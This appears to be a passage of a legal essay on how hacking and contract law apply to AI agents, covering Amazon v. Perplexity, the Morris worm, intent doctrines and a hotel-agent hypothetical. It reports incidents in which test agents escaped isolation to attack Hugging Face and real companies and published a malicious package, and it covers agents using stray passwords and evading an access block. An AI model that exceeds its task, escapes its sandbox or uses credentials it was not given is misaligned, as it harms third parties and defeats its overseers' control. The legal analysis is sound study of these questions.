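The defence would reply that the line in the prompt is more like the police department's rule in *Van Buren* than a lock. The hotel gave the model the records and then let the public use the model. The picture of a gate that is either up or down also depends on the constancy assumption, which fails here because the chatbot may refuse a question one day and answer it the next. A visitor who asked innocently could receive the phone number as easily as one who lied.

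Under an American criminal statute the defence seems to have the better argument, at least until the Supreme Court decides whether a policy can make access unauthorised. The defence is stronger still if the information is in the prompt or the weights rather than in a separate database, because everyone who may use the model runs the same calculation on the same material, and there is no restricted area to enter. A visitor who lies to get information that the chatbot would give anyone has not bypassed any restriction on access, because after *Van Buren* a bad purpose does not make permitted access unauthorised.

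English law might well reach the opposite result. Under the 1990 Act, causing a computer to display data counts as accessing that data, and only a person can consent, so the chatbot's answer is not in itself permission. After *Allison*, a guest's right to see one booking doesn't extend to another. The defence would have to argue that the hotel consented when it put the chatbot online with access to every record.

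The intended-function test still works well when someone takes control of a machine. Hugging Face's production workers existed to process datasets, and OpenAI's agents used them in July 2026 to run their own commands. The intruders were learned systems, but that doesn't affect the test because the programs they misused were conventional and had a clear function. The same reasoning should apply if a stranger's message leads the hotel's agent to run the stranger's commands on the hotel's computers. The agent is meant to read messages, but the hotel never agreed to let strangers operate its computers.

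### How Perplexity's shopping assistant worked

All these cases assume the court knows who entered the computer. With an AI agent, who entered may be the main dispute, as it was in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, the first federal appeals court decision on AI agents and the CFAA.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it shops:

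1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to operate in the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray recount that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused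 Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk, and in November it sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Two appeals judges suspended the order about a week later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

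Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it used them to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but the company switched to new ones. The court held that once Facebook had withdrawn permission, the users' consent was not enough to authorize access. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank with a shotgun. The bank can keep that person out even though the friend agreed to the visit.

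Perplexity looked likely to lose on that reasoning, because Amazon had plainly refused permission and the Assistant was working inside password-protected accounts. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Tung said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

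### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The panel, which included Tung, ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Following *Van Buren*, the panel took access to mean entering a computer system. It first considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's system, and found that it had not, because only the user's browser exchanged messages with Amazon's servers. The court took this account of the system largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations. EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

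The panel then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the panel read that word to mean a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant to do so.

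If the Assistant is a tool, someone else must have done the accessing, but a tool can have more than one operator. The user chose the task, and Perplexity's servers worked out the steps. Amazon argued that because Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant, it was very different from a passive browser. Perplexity compared it to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel did not choose between the analogies. It held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.

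That seems right for an ordinary shopping request. The customer has an Amazon account and uses software to shop with it. The assumption that software is its user's instrument holds well enough here, even though no person chose each click.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on two grounds. First, the earlier court had focused on permission and assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures gained access. Second, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook, while everything between Perplexity and Amazon passed through the user's computer. The panel found some support in a 2022 ruling on BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's machine. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but the company's servers did not contact the website in either case.

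California's statute defines access more broadly, covering, for example, causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions. But the panel held that it still concerns the person who gains access or causes it, and here too that person was the user.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, its customers might be criminals for having helped. The concern is reasonable, but treating the user as the one who gains access doesn't remove the user's risk. In McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against the users. After *Van Buren*, a customer who logs in to their own account can answer that they are entitled to access it, but someone who sends an agent into another person's account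 can't.

### The limits of the decision

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, on an early record. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, and declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself gain access. Other kinds of claim, including tort claims, also remain open.

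The decision depends heavily on the route the messages took. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, Amazon would receive the same clicks for the same customers, but Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon's directly. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn developers that this could change the outcome. The distinction makes more sense if access means entering a computer than if the law's only purpose is to identify who chose to shop. If access means entry, somebody has to identify which machine entered and who was operating it.

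Goldman points to an older case that may be hard to reconcile with the ruling. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which had supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets in bulk. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software while RMG helped, for instance by passing their requests through many internet addresses. A supplier that helps enough becomes the legally responsible actor, but the Perplexity panel did not say how much help is enough.

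Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, and the Ninth Circuit refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depends on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could reopen the question of access.

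Amazon has turned to its terms of service, which the panel said it could still enforce. That September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told shoppers that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had accepted. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to companies such as Perplexity. Contract law can still give a website a meaningful remedy. LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, but after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

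### When nobody asked for the visit

The hotel's agent entered the supplier's system although no one had asked it to. Authorization is the easier element to decide. If the supplier had given the hotel the password to check stock, the gate was probably up, although the supplier might say it had meant to admit only people. If the password belonged to one of the supplier's own employees and ended up in the shared file by accident, the gate was down. It makes no difference that the password worked, just as it made none that Morris's worm guessed one correctly.

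If the agent in the example of the employee's password runs on the deployer's servers, the facts that suggested the user gained access in Amazon's case no longer all support the same answer.

| | Who wanted the visit | Whose machines contacted the site | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | The company and its users | The company's | The company |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user | The user's | The user |
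| The hotel's agent | Nobody | The deployer's | Undecided |

The supplier can argue that the hotel started the agent, gave it the shared file and stood to benefit from what it learned about stock, and that a business should be responsible for the systems its tools enter. But in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the user had asked for help specifically on Amazon's site, while the hotel may have asked only for enough towels. If starting an agent were enough, every user would gain access, in the legal sense, to any computer their agent happened to enter. The panel's concern about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability weighs strongly against that result.

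The deployer is the better candidate. Its machines contacted the supplier's, whereas Perplexity's never contacted Amazon's. The deployer also chose the agent's tools, and it could have limited the agent to approved websites or to passwords the hotel had expressly supplied. The panel said this sort of control might lead to a different answer. The deployer would reply that it never chose this supplier and knew nothing about the login. It might add that a company that rents out servers does not access every website its customers contact. The comparison is imperfect, since a server company normally carries out its customers' instructions, and here no customer gave one.

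The supplier could argue against the developer that training produced the agent's tendency to use a stray password. That might explain why the login happened, but it would not show that the developer entered the system. The supplier's case is slightly stronger if the developer's servers also generated each of the agent's steps while it worked. Even so, Perplexity's servers also sent step-by-step instructions, and the panel held that this was not access. The case is weaker still against a developer that only trained the model and handed over the weights.

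OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in the Hugging Face attack, so a court would not have to decide which of the three gained access. It would only have to decide whether a company gains access when its agents enter a computer that none of its staff chose.

A court might answer that no person gained access. The panel held that the CFAA contemplates access by a person, and a tool is not one. The supplier would then have no claim under the CFAA, even though it had plainly barred access. The California statute might still help the supplier, because it also covers a person who causes the access, and a deployer can cause a login it never requested. The British offence likewise begins with causing a computer to perform a function. In Amazon's case, the distinction between accessing a system and causing access made no difference, since the user had both caused the visit and wanted it. For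 the hotel's agent, that distinction could determine whether anyone satisfies the external elements.

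## Computer misuse: whose intent counts

Hacking offences require a mental element, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness, as well as proof that the deployer gained access to the supplier's stock system. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the law assumes a human intended the break-in. Nobody at the hotel, the deployer or the developer intended this one. Because the CFAA lets a victim sue only over a violation of the Act, the supplier must prove the same mental element in a civil claim as a prosecutor would in a criminal case, though to a lower standard of proof.

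### What each offence requires

The main offences in the American and British statutes differ in what a person must intend or know.

| Offence | Mental element for the access or act | Mental element for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorization | No damage required |
| US: sending harmful code | Knowing transmission of a program or command | Intent to cause damage |
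| US: reckless damage | Intentional access without authorization | Recklessness |
| US: damage and loss | Intentional access without authorization | None |
| UK, section 1: access | Intent to secure access, knowing it is unauthorized | No damage required |
| UK, section 3: impairment | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized | Intent or recklessness |

A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. In both countries, recklessness is enough only for the harm. An American prosecutor relying on the reckless-damage offence must first prove that the defendant meant to get into the computer, and a British one must prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorized. The same is true of a more serious British offence, added in 2015, that covers acts risking serious damage to such things as human welfare or the economy. "There's no such thing as negligently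 hacking someone", as the software developer Laurie Voss (2026) puts it in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*

### Why Morris was guilty

Robert Morris did not intend his 1988 worm to halt anything, but it halted much of the early internet. He had even tried to limit the copying. The worm checked whether each computer was already running a copy and, if so, normally moved on. An administrator could have defeated it by making a computer always report that it was running a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer.

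At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and so causes loss by damaging information or preventing its use. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The appeals court disagreed, because a provision of the original 1984 law had stated the required mental state twice, once for the access and once for what followed, and Congress kept only the first when it rewrote the law in 1986. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Morris intended to enter other people's computers, and the program he wrote to guess their passwords was evidence that he did. The current "damage and loss" offence still works this way.

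Morris did not pick the individual computers, because the worm found its own targets. He was guilty because he released it to enter computers of that kind. The British Act likewise provides expressly that the intent need not concern any particular computer. A criminal who tells an AI agent to break into any hospital it can find therefore intends the access, even if the agent picks the hospital and works out the method. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and treats the agent in such a case as the criminal's instrument.

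*Morris* is less helpful to a prosecutor when nobody chose to enter someone else's computer. In 1986 Congress also changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", a stricter standard. The Senate committee's report explained that access had to be the person's "conscious objective", and that the law should not cover people who entered someone else's files by accident.

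### Applying the rule to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's staff intended some break-ins in July 2026, because the tests required agents to attack programs. A prosecutor might argue that this intent is enough, since Morris didn't choose his targets either. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test programs, so the access its staff intended was authorized, and intending it is different from intending unauthorized access to someone else's systems.

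Anthropic's incidents lack a different part of the mental element, knowledge of the facts that made the access unauthorized. The staff who set the task did not know that the model could reach a real company. They did ask for break-ins, but only into targets they described as simulated, so Claude Opus 4.7 was arguably doing roughly what it had been asked to do when it attacked a real company.

| | What people set out to do | Missing mental element |
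|---|---|---|
| Morris's worm | Enter other people's computers | None |
| OpenAI's agents | Attack isolated test programs | Intent to enter an outside computer |
| Anthropic's models | Attack targets described as simulated | Awareness that a target was real |
| The hotel's agent | Keep the hotel supplied | Intent to enter anyone's computer |

The offence of sending harmful code does not apply either, although what Claude Mythos 5 did looks very much like transmitting a harmful program. It published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, but no person knew that the package was going to a public registry, let alone intended it to damage anything there.

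### The argument over prosecution

Prosecutors had charged nobody over these incidents by mid-October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, thinks this is right under current law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge".

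The department's charging policy supports Bailey. Johnson reports that prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, a week after the attack ended. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not stop Hugging Face from suing, but Hugging Face would face much the same problem because of the word "intentionally" in the statute.

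In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order creates no new offence, as Alston & Bird point out, and seems to be aimed at people who deliberately use agents for crime. FBI director Kash Patel described a similar priority to Congress in September. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes him as wanting to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act".

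The best-known statement on the other side came from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, at a Senate hearing on September 30. Ohm invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident. The result, Ohm said, "would read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession. The substitution effectively shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element, intent. An employee who breaks into a computer has an intention. American law can attribute that intention to the employer if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but an AI agent is not legally an employee.

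Ohm did not claim that the substitution proved a crime, and accepted in the same testimony that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Ohm pointed to other existing law, such as state tort claims and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and urged Congress to write new rules. The proposed rules included strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

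### What a company knows after the first incident

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued for liability more directly, telling Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, another break-in would be at least "knowing". When Kajunju said this, Meta and Google had already disclosed incidents of their own, and OpenAI had said that its models accessed Australian government systems without permission.

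How strong this is depends on what exactly the company knows. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Someone starting a single run could reasonably expect no break-in. But if the company started another 141,006 runs under the same conditions, it should expect about three more incidents, and the chance of having none would be only about

e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

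The company would know almost for certain that one of its agents would break in somewhere, without knowing which agent or where. A large construction company can be just as sure that, over enough years, one of its workers will die in a fall, and nobody says it intends the death. Courts would probably treat the AI company the same way, especially as the Senate report requires access to be a conscious objective. The argument for intent becomes much stronger if the company knows that a particular task leads to a break-in half the time and runs it anyway, and at some point its claim that it did not want the break-in stops being believable.

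A Swiss art project came close to testing this. Voss describes the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that artists gave $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from darknet markets. In 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. Nobody had asked for drugs, but anyone could expect a bot buying at random from a market full of drugs to buy some eventually. The police held the bot for three months and returned everything except the pills. No one was charged, so no court had to decide whether the artists had intended the purchase.

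### Innocent agents and wilful blindness

Prosecutors have several established ways to reach someone who had another person commit the forbidden act, or who claims not to have known about it. The oldest covers acts done through an innocent agent. Suppose a hotel manager gives a new receptionist a supplier's password and falsely says that the supplier has allowed its use. The receptionist commits no crime by logging in, but the manager is guilty of the unauthorized access. A general federal provision covers such cases by punishing anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be a crime if the person who caused it had done it directly.

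Replacing the receptionist with an AI agent wouldn't change the result, since nobody needs to decide whether the agent can have a guilty mind. But the doctrine only attributes the act to the manager, who is guilty because they already had the intent. It can't create intent for a company whose staff had none. Voss illustrates this with the difference between ordering a dog to attack and owning a dog that attacks unprompted.

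*Wilful blindness* can substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Ignoring a known risk isn't enough. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

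OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the company continued the tests in July. A prosecutor could use this as evidence of carelessness, perhaps serious carelessness. To prove wilful blindness, the prosecutor would need more, such as proof that a manager suspected the agents were attacking outside computers and told the staff not to open the logs. There is no public evidence of that. Even with such proof, the prosecutor would have established only knowledge, and the American access offences require intent.

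Alston & Bird think wilful blindness could matter most when a user gives a capable agent a broad task and deliberately avoids asking how it gets results. That seems right for a company that keeps receiving its competitors' private price lists and never asks where they come from. The firm also suggests that courts may ask whether the access was a foreseeable result of the instructions. But foreseeability is usually a test for negligence, and a court that treated a foreseeable break-in as an intended one would be changing what the offence requires.

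### Recklessness

Recklessness fits the facts of July much better. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company plausibly risks liability when it switches off safeguards, asks a strong model to exploit software and leaves some connection to the outside. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor quoted by Tucker, believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing.

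There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk. OpenAI had co-authored the paper introducing ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks its agents were attempting. Voss reports that in the paper's tests GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the model got the other 90 through weaknesses it was not assigned. When OpenAI's normal safety filters were on, they stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. OpenAI then ran the July tests with reduced safeguards.

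These figures show that OpenAI knew its models would take unassigned routes and that its filters worked, but not that it expected agents to leave the test environment and attack another company. OpenAI's defenders compare the test to a crash test with the brakes removed, since its purpose was to measure what the models could do and the isolated environment was meant to contain them. The comparison is reasonable for the first run but weaker for runs that started after agents had reached the internet.

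But the reckless-damage offence requires intentional access, and *AI Gone Rogue* gives this requirement too little attention. The paper cites *Bowen v. Porsche* in support, a case about a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. The carmaker meant to send the update and access the car's system, and Morris also meant to gain access. Neither case allows a prosecutor to prove recklessness about access instead of intent.

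Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision about safeguards, the risks considered, and who approved it, because companies can use the record to answer an accusation of recklessness. Their accusers can also use it, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo with the words "the agents may escape" proves awareness. A company is better protected if the memo also records what it did about the risk.

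Prosecutors may hesitate to bring charges even where recklessness is clearly enough. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although investigators found that it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but the Hugging Face attack had no equivalent of that driver.

### Adding employees' knowledge together

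In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its staff knew, even if no single person knew all of it. The bank therefore could not avoid liability by dividing the work among its employees.

OpenAI researchers who worked on the ExploitGym paper knew that models left their assigned route. One team knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, and the on-call staff knew in June about a message board. Others knew that safeguards were off. Combining what all these people knew makes the company look much better informed than any one of them may have been.

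Adding up what several people knew still does not produce a decision to enter another company's computers. Several people can each know part of a fact, but it is hard to see how several people who intend lawful things can together intend a crime, and American courts have been reluctant to combine people's states of mind to establish intent. Collective knowledge would therefore help most under a statute that based liability on what a company knew or should have known. It would help less in England, where courts traditionally look for one sufficiently senior person who had the whole mental element. Parliament widened the group of managers who count for economic crimes in 2023, and the government proposed in 2025 to do the same for all crimes, but neither change combines several people's knowledge.

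### The system's written reasoning

The only explicit statements of purpose in these cases came from the models. OpenAI's account of the attack, quoted by Above the Law, described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. One agent wrote that its task did not include Hugging Face, then took part anyway. That sentence would be strong evidence of intent if a human defendant had written it in a diary.

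Someone could try to use it in at least three ways. The first is to treat the intent as the model's own, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent read "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person or a company. Voss reports that Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch built the best case they could for punishing AI systems by analogy with corporations, then concluded that the benefits wouldn't justify the legal changes. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose placing legal duties directly on AI systems, which can already read and reason about laws. That might make the systems behave better, but it wouldn't by itself give a prosecutor someone to charge.

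The second is to attribute the model's apparent intent to the company. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue for something like this in *The Phantom Agent*. They regard legal intent as a tool for deciding who is responsible for an act, not a description of anyone's mental state, so a court could assign it to the humans behind a system that is not a person. Courts routinely infer and attribute intent, but usually from one person to another or to a company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". A criminal court that invented a new rule after the act would also be unfair to the defendant, but Congress could adopt such a rule for future conduct.

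The third use needs no new law, because it treats the reasoning as a document that staff may have read. If an engineer reads that an agent is about to use a stolen password on another company's server, and lets it continue because the result will be interesting, the engineer's own intent is at issue from then on. The agent's reasoning then matters as evidence of what the engineer knew. It matters much less if nobody read it until the investigation, and it may in any case misstate why the model acted.

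Reading a model's reasoning is one of the better ways to stop an attack, but it can also create knowledge that a prosecutor could use, which gives companies a reason not to look. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits the advantage of staying ignorant, but it applies only to people who already suspect the truth.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two U.S. senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, want to close the gap by amending the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would create criminal and civil liability for two groups, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

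- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

The U.S. Attorney General and the state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

The developer rule replaces intent with something close to negligence. Nearly every developer of an advanced model has reason to know that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A court could judge that using the test results, the warnings and the isolation measures, and employees' combined knowledge would at last be useful. But negligence is an unusually low standard for a crime that can lead to prison, and it is much easier to defend as a basis for making a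 company pay.

The operator rule is less clear, because accounts of it differ. Mills describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent, which then recklessly causes damage. The operator would then need to know only that the agent is running, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means for a machine. 葉's account can be read to require that the operator know the agent will cause damage recklessly, which would be very hard to prove against a hotel. In Roll Call's simpler version, the plan Hawley announced the day before the hearing would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. This version would be the easiest to apply, because a court would consider the state of mind of the person who deployed the agent.

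Early October reports also differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Bailey objects that even an amendment might not help, because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. *Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly that laws written for one new technology tend to be brittle and to protect established companies. The objection has some merit. If a conventional program with a badly written search routine broke into a supplier's system, the supplier would be no better off than if an AI agent had done it, yet only the agent's maker would face the new offence. Congress could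 meet the objection with a rule for any software that chooses its own targets, which would include Morris's worm.

Several Republican senators worry instead about competition with China. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott argued at the hearing that the United States must not fall behind. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Neither argument bears much on this bill, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable under it.

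### The found password

Nobody had told the hotel's agent to look for passwords, and nobody knew that night that it had found and used one. The supplier's CFAA claim over the stock information therefore fails for lack of intent, whichever company a court treats as having gained access. A claim for reckless damage would fail even if someone had intended the access, because reading stock levels does not impair the system. Under English law, no one committed the offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because no one had the knowledge it requires.

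The answer changes if the purchasing manager typed "use any login you can find" knowing that the supplier had not given the hotel a login. The manager need not have named the supplier, just as Morris did not name his targets. There would still be no offence if the manager honestly believed that every password in the file belonged to the hotel.

The manager's position also changes once the log shows the login the next morning. If the manager then leaves the agent and the file in place because the stock figures are useful, a second login that night would look as if the manager intended it. The manager should instead take the password out of the agent's reach, keep the log and tell the supplier.

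The deployer may learn how often this happens across its 50,000 hotels. If one agent in 500 uses a stray password each night, that is 100 unauthorized logins a night. The deployer then knows that they are happening, though it may not know where. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that the deployer intended any of them, unless it kept the feature because the extra information improved its product. If the Hawley-Murphy bill became law and the deployer counted as a developer, it would also have to explain why it had not used a few lines of conventional code to limit the agent to passwords the hotel had assigned to it.

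## Contract: when an AI agent's act binds the person it acts for

The towel supplier's computer confirmed an order in the hotel's name for 10,000 towels, and the supplier now expects $50,000 instead of the usual $500. Its claim does not depend on anyone at the hotel having a guilty mind. A court must first decide whether there is a contract. If there is, the law of mistake may let the hotel avoid it.

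A contract requires agreement, and nobody at the hotel considered this order. If the supplier's computer accepted it automatically, nobody at the supplier considered it either. *Spirits in the Material World*, a study of software agents in electronic commerce, divides the problem into three requirements: the parties must be legal persons, have the legal capacity to contract, and agree on the same thing.

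To decide whether parties agreed, courts look mainly at what they said and did, not at what they privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000, and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The towel supplier therefore needs only an outward act by the hotel that a reasonable seller would treat as an order. The hotel will reply that the software sent the order and the hotel did nothing. Whether the order counts as the hotel's act depends on *attribution*, the legal rules for treating an act as a particular person's.

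### Software as the buyer's tool

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held the insurer to a car policy that its computer had wrongly reinstated after an accident. The judges wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They relied on the tracing assumption, reasoning that a computer follows the directions of its human programmers.

Legislators later put the same result into statutes. The main American one is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), known as UETA. It is a model text for state legislatures, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. It reaches the hotel in three steps:

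1. An *electronic agent* is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. The drafters describe it as its user's tool.
2. Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comment counts what the person's electronic agent does. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when stock levels fall within set limits, which is almost exactly the midnight towel program.
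3. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew about it.

The drafters also wrote that when no person agrees at the time, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The towel program involves both, since a programmer typed the number 100 and the hotel runs the program every night. Nobody programmed the AI agent to order any particular quantity, so the intention has to come from its use alone. The hotel connected the agent to its purchasing account and relied on it to keep the cupboards full. That shows that the hotel intended to buy towels through the agent, but hardly that it intended to buy 10,000.

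UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could perform only within its preset programming, but added that artificial intelligence might, within the Act's useful life, produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically." Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognize the new abilities. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also treats UETA as applying to purchases by AI agents. A court is therefore unlikely to hold that the hotel's agent is too sophisticated to be an electronic agent.

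But attributing an act to the user doesn't settle its legal effect. The introductory note to UETA states that the actions of these machines will bind their users, though the Act's own provisions are more qualified. Section 9 leaves the effect of an attributed record to the context and the parties' agreement, and section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. The supplier can establish that the hotel ordered 10,000 towels, but the hotel can still raise any defence it would have had if a manager had sent the order.

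Section 10 provides one defence that companies can arrange in advance. Suppose the hotel and the supplier had agreed that the supplier's system would query any order above 1,000 towels, and that neither side would proceed until the hotel confirmed it. If the hotel followed this procedure but the supplier's system skipped the query, the hotel could avoid the order, provided the query would have revealed the error. Without such a procedure, an error by the hotel's own software falls under the general law of mistake, which Singapore's courts applied to trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2*.

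### Rules that recognize the contract but do not attribute it

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 matters most in New York, which has not adopted the UETA. Under the Act as it appears in the U.S. Code (2011), a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. The Act has no attribution rule of its own, so the supplier must find one elsewhere, probably in case law like *Bockhorst*.

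The *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), from the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL, sets a similar rule for international sales. Under article 12, a contract does not fail solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The convention covers businesses in different countries and excludes purchases for personal or household use. According to a UNCITRAL status table (2026), Singapore and Russia are parties, China has signed but not ratified it, and Germany and Japan have neither signed nor ratified it.

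Under Article 11 of the convention, a website that lets anybody place orders is normally an invitation to make offers. The agent's order would then be the offer, and there would be no contract until the supplier accepted it. If the supplier had neither confirmed nor shipped by morning, the hotel could usually withdraw the order by telephone. The hotel should therefore check the confirmation log early.

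### Air Canada's chatbot

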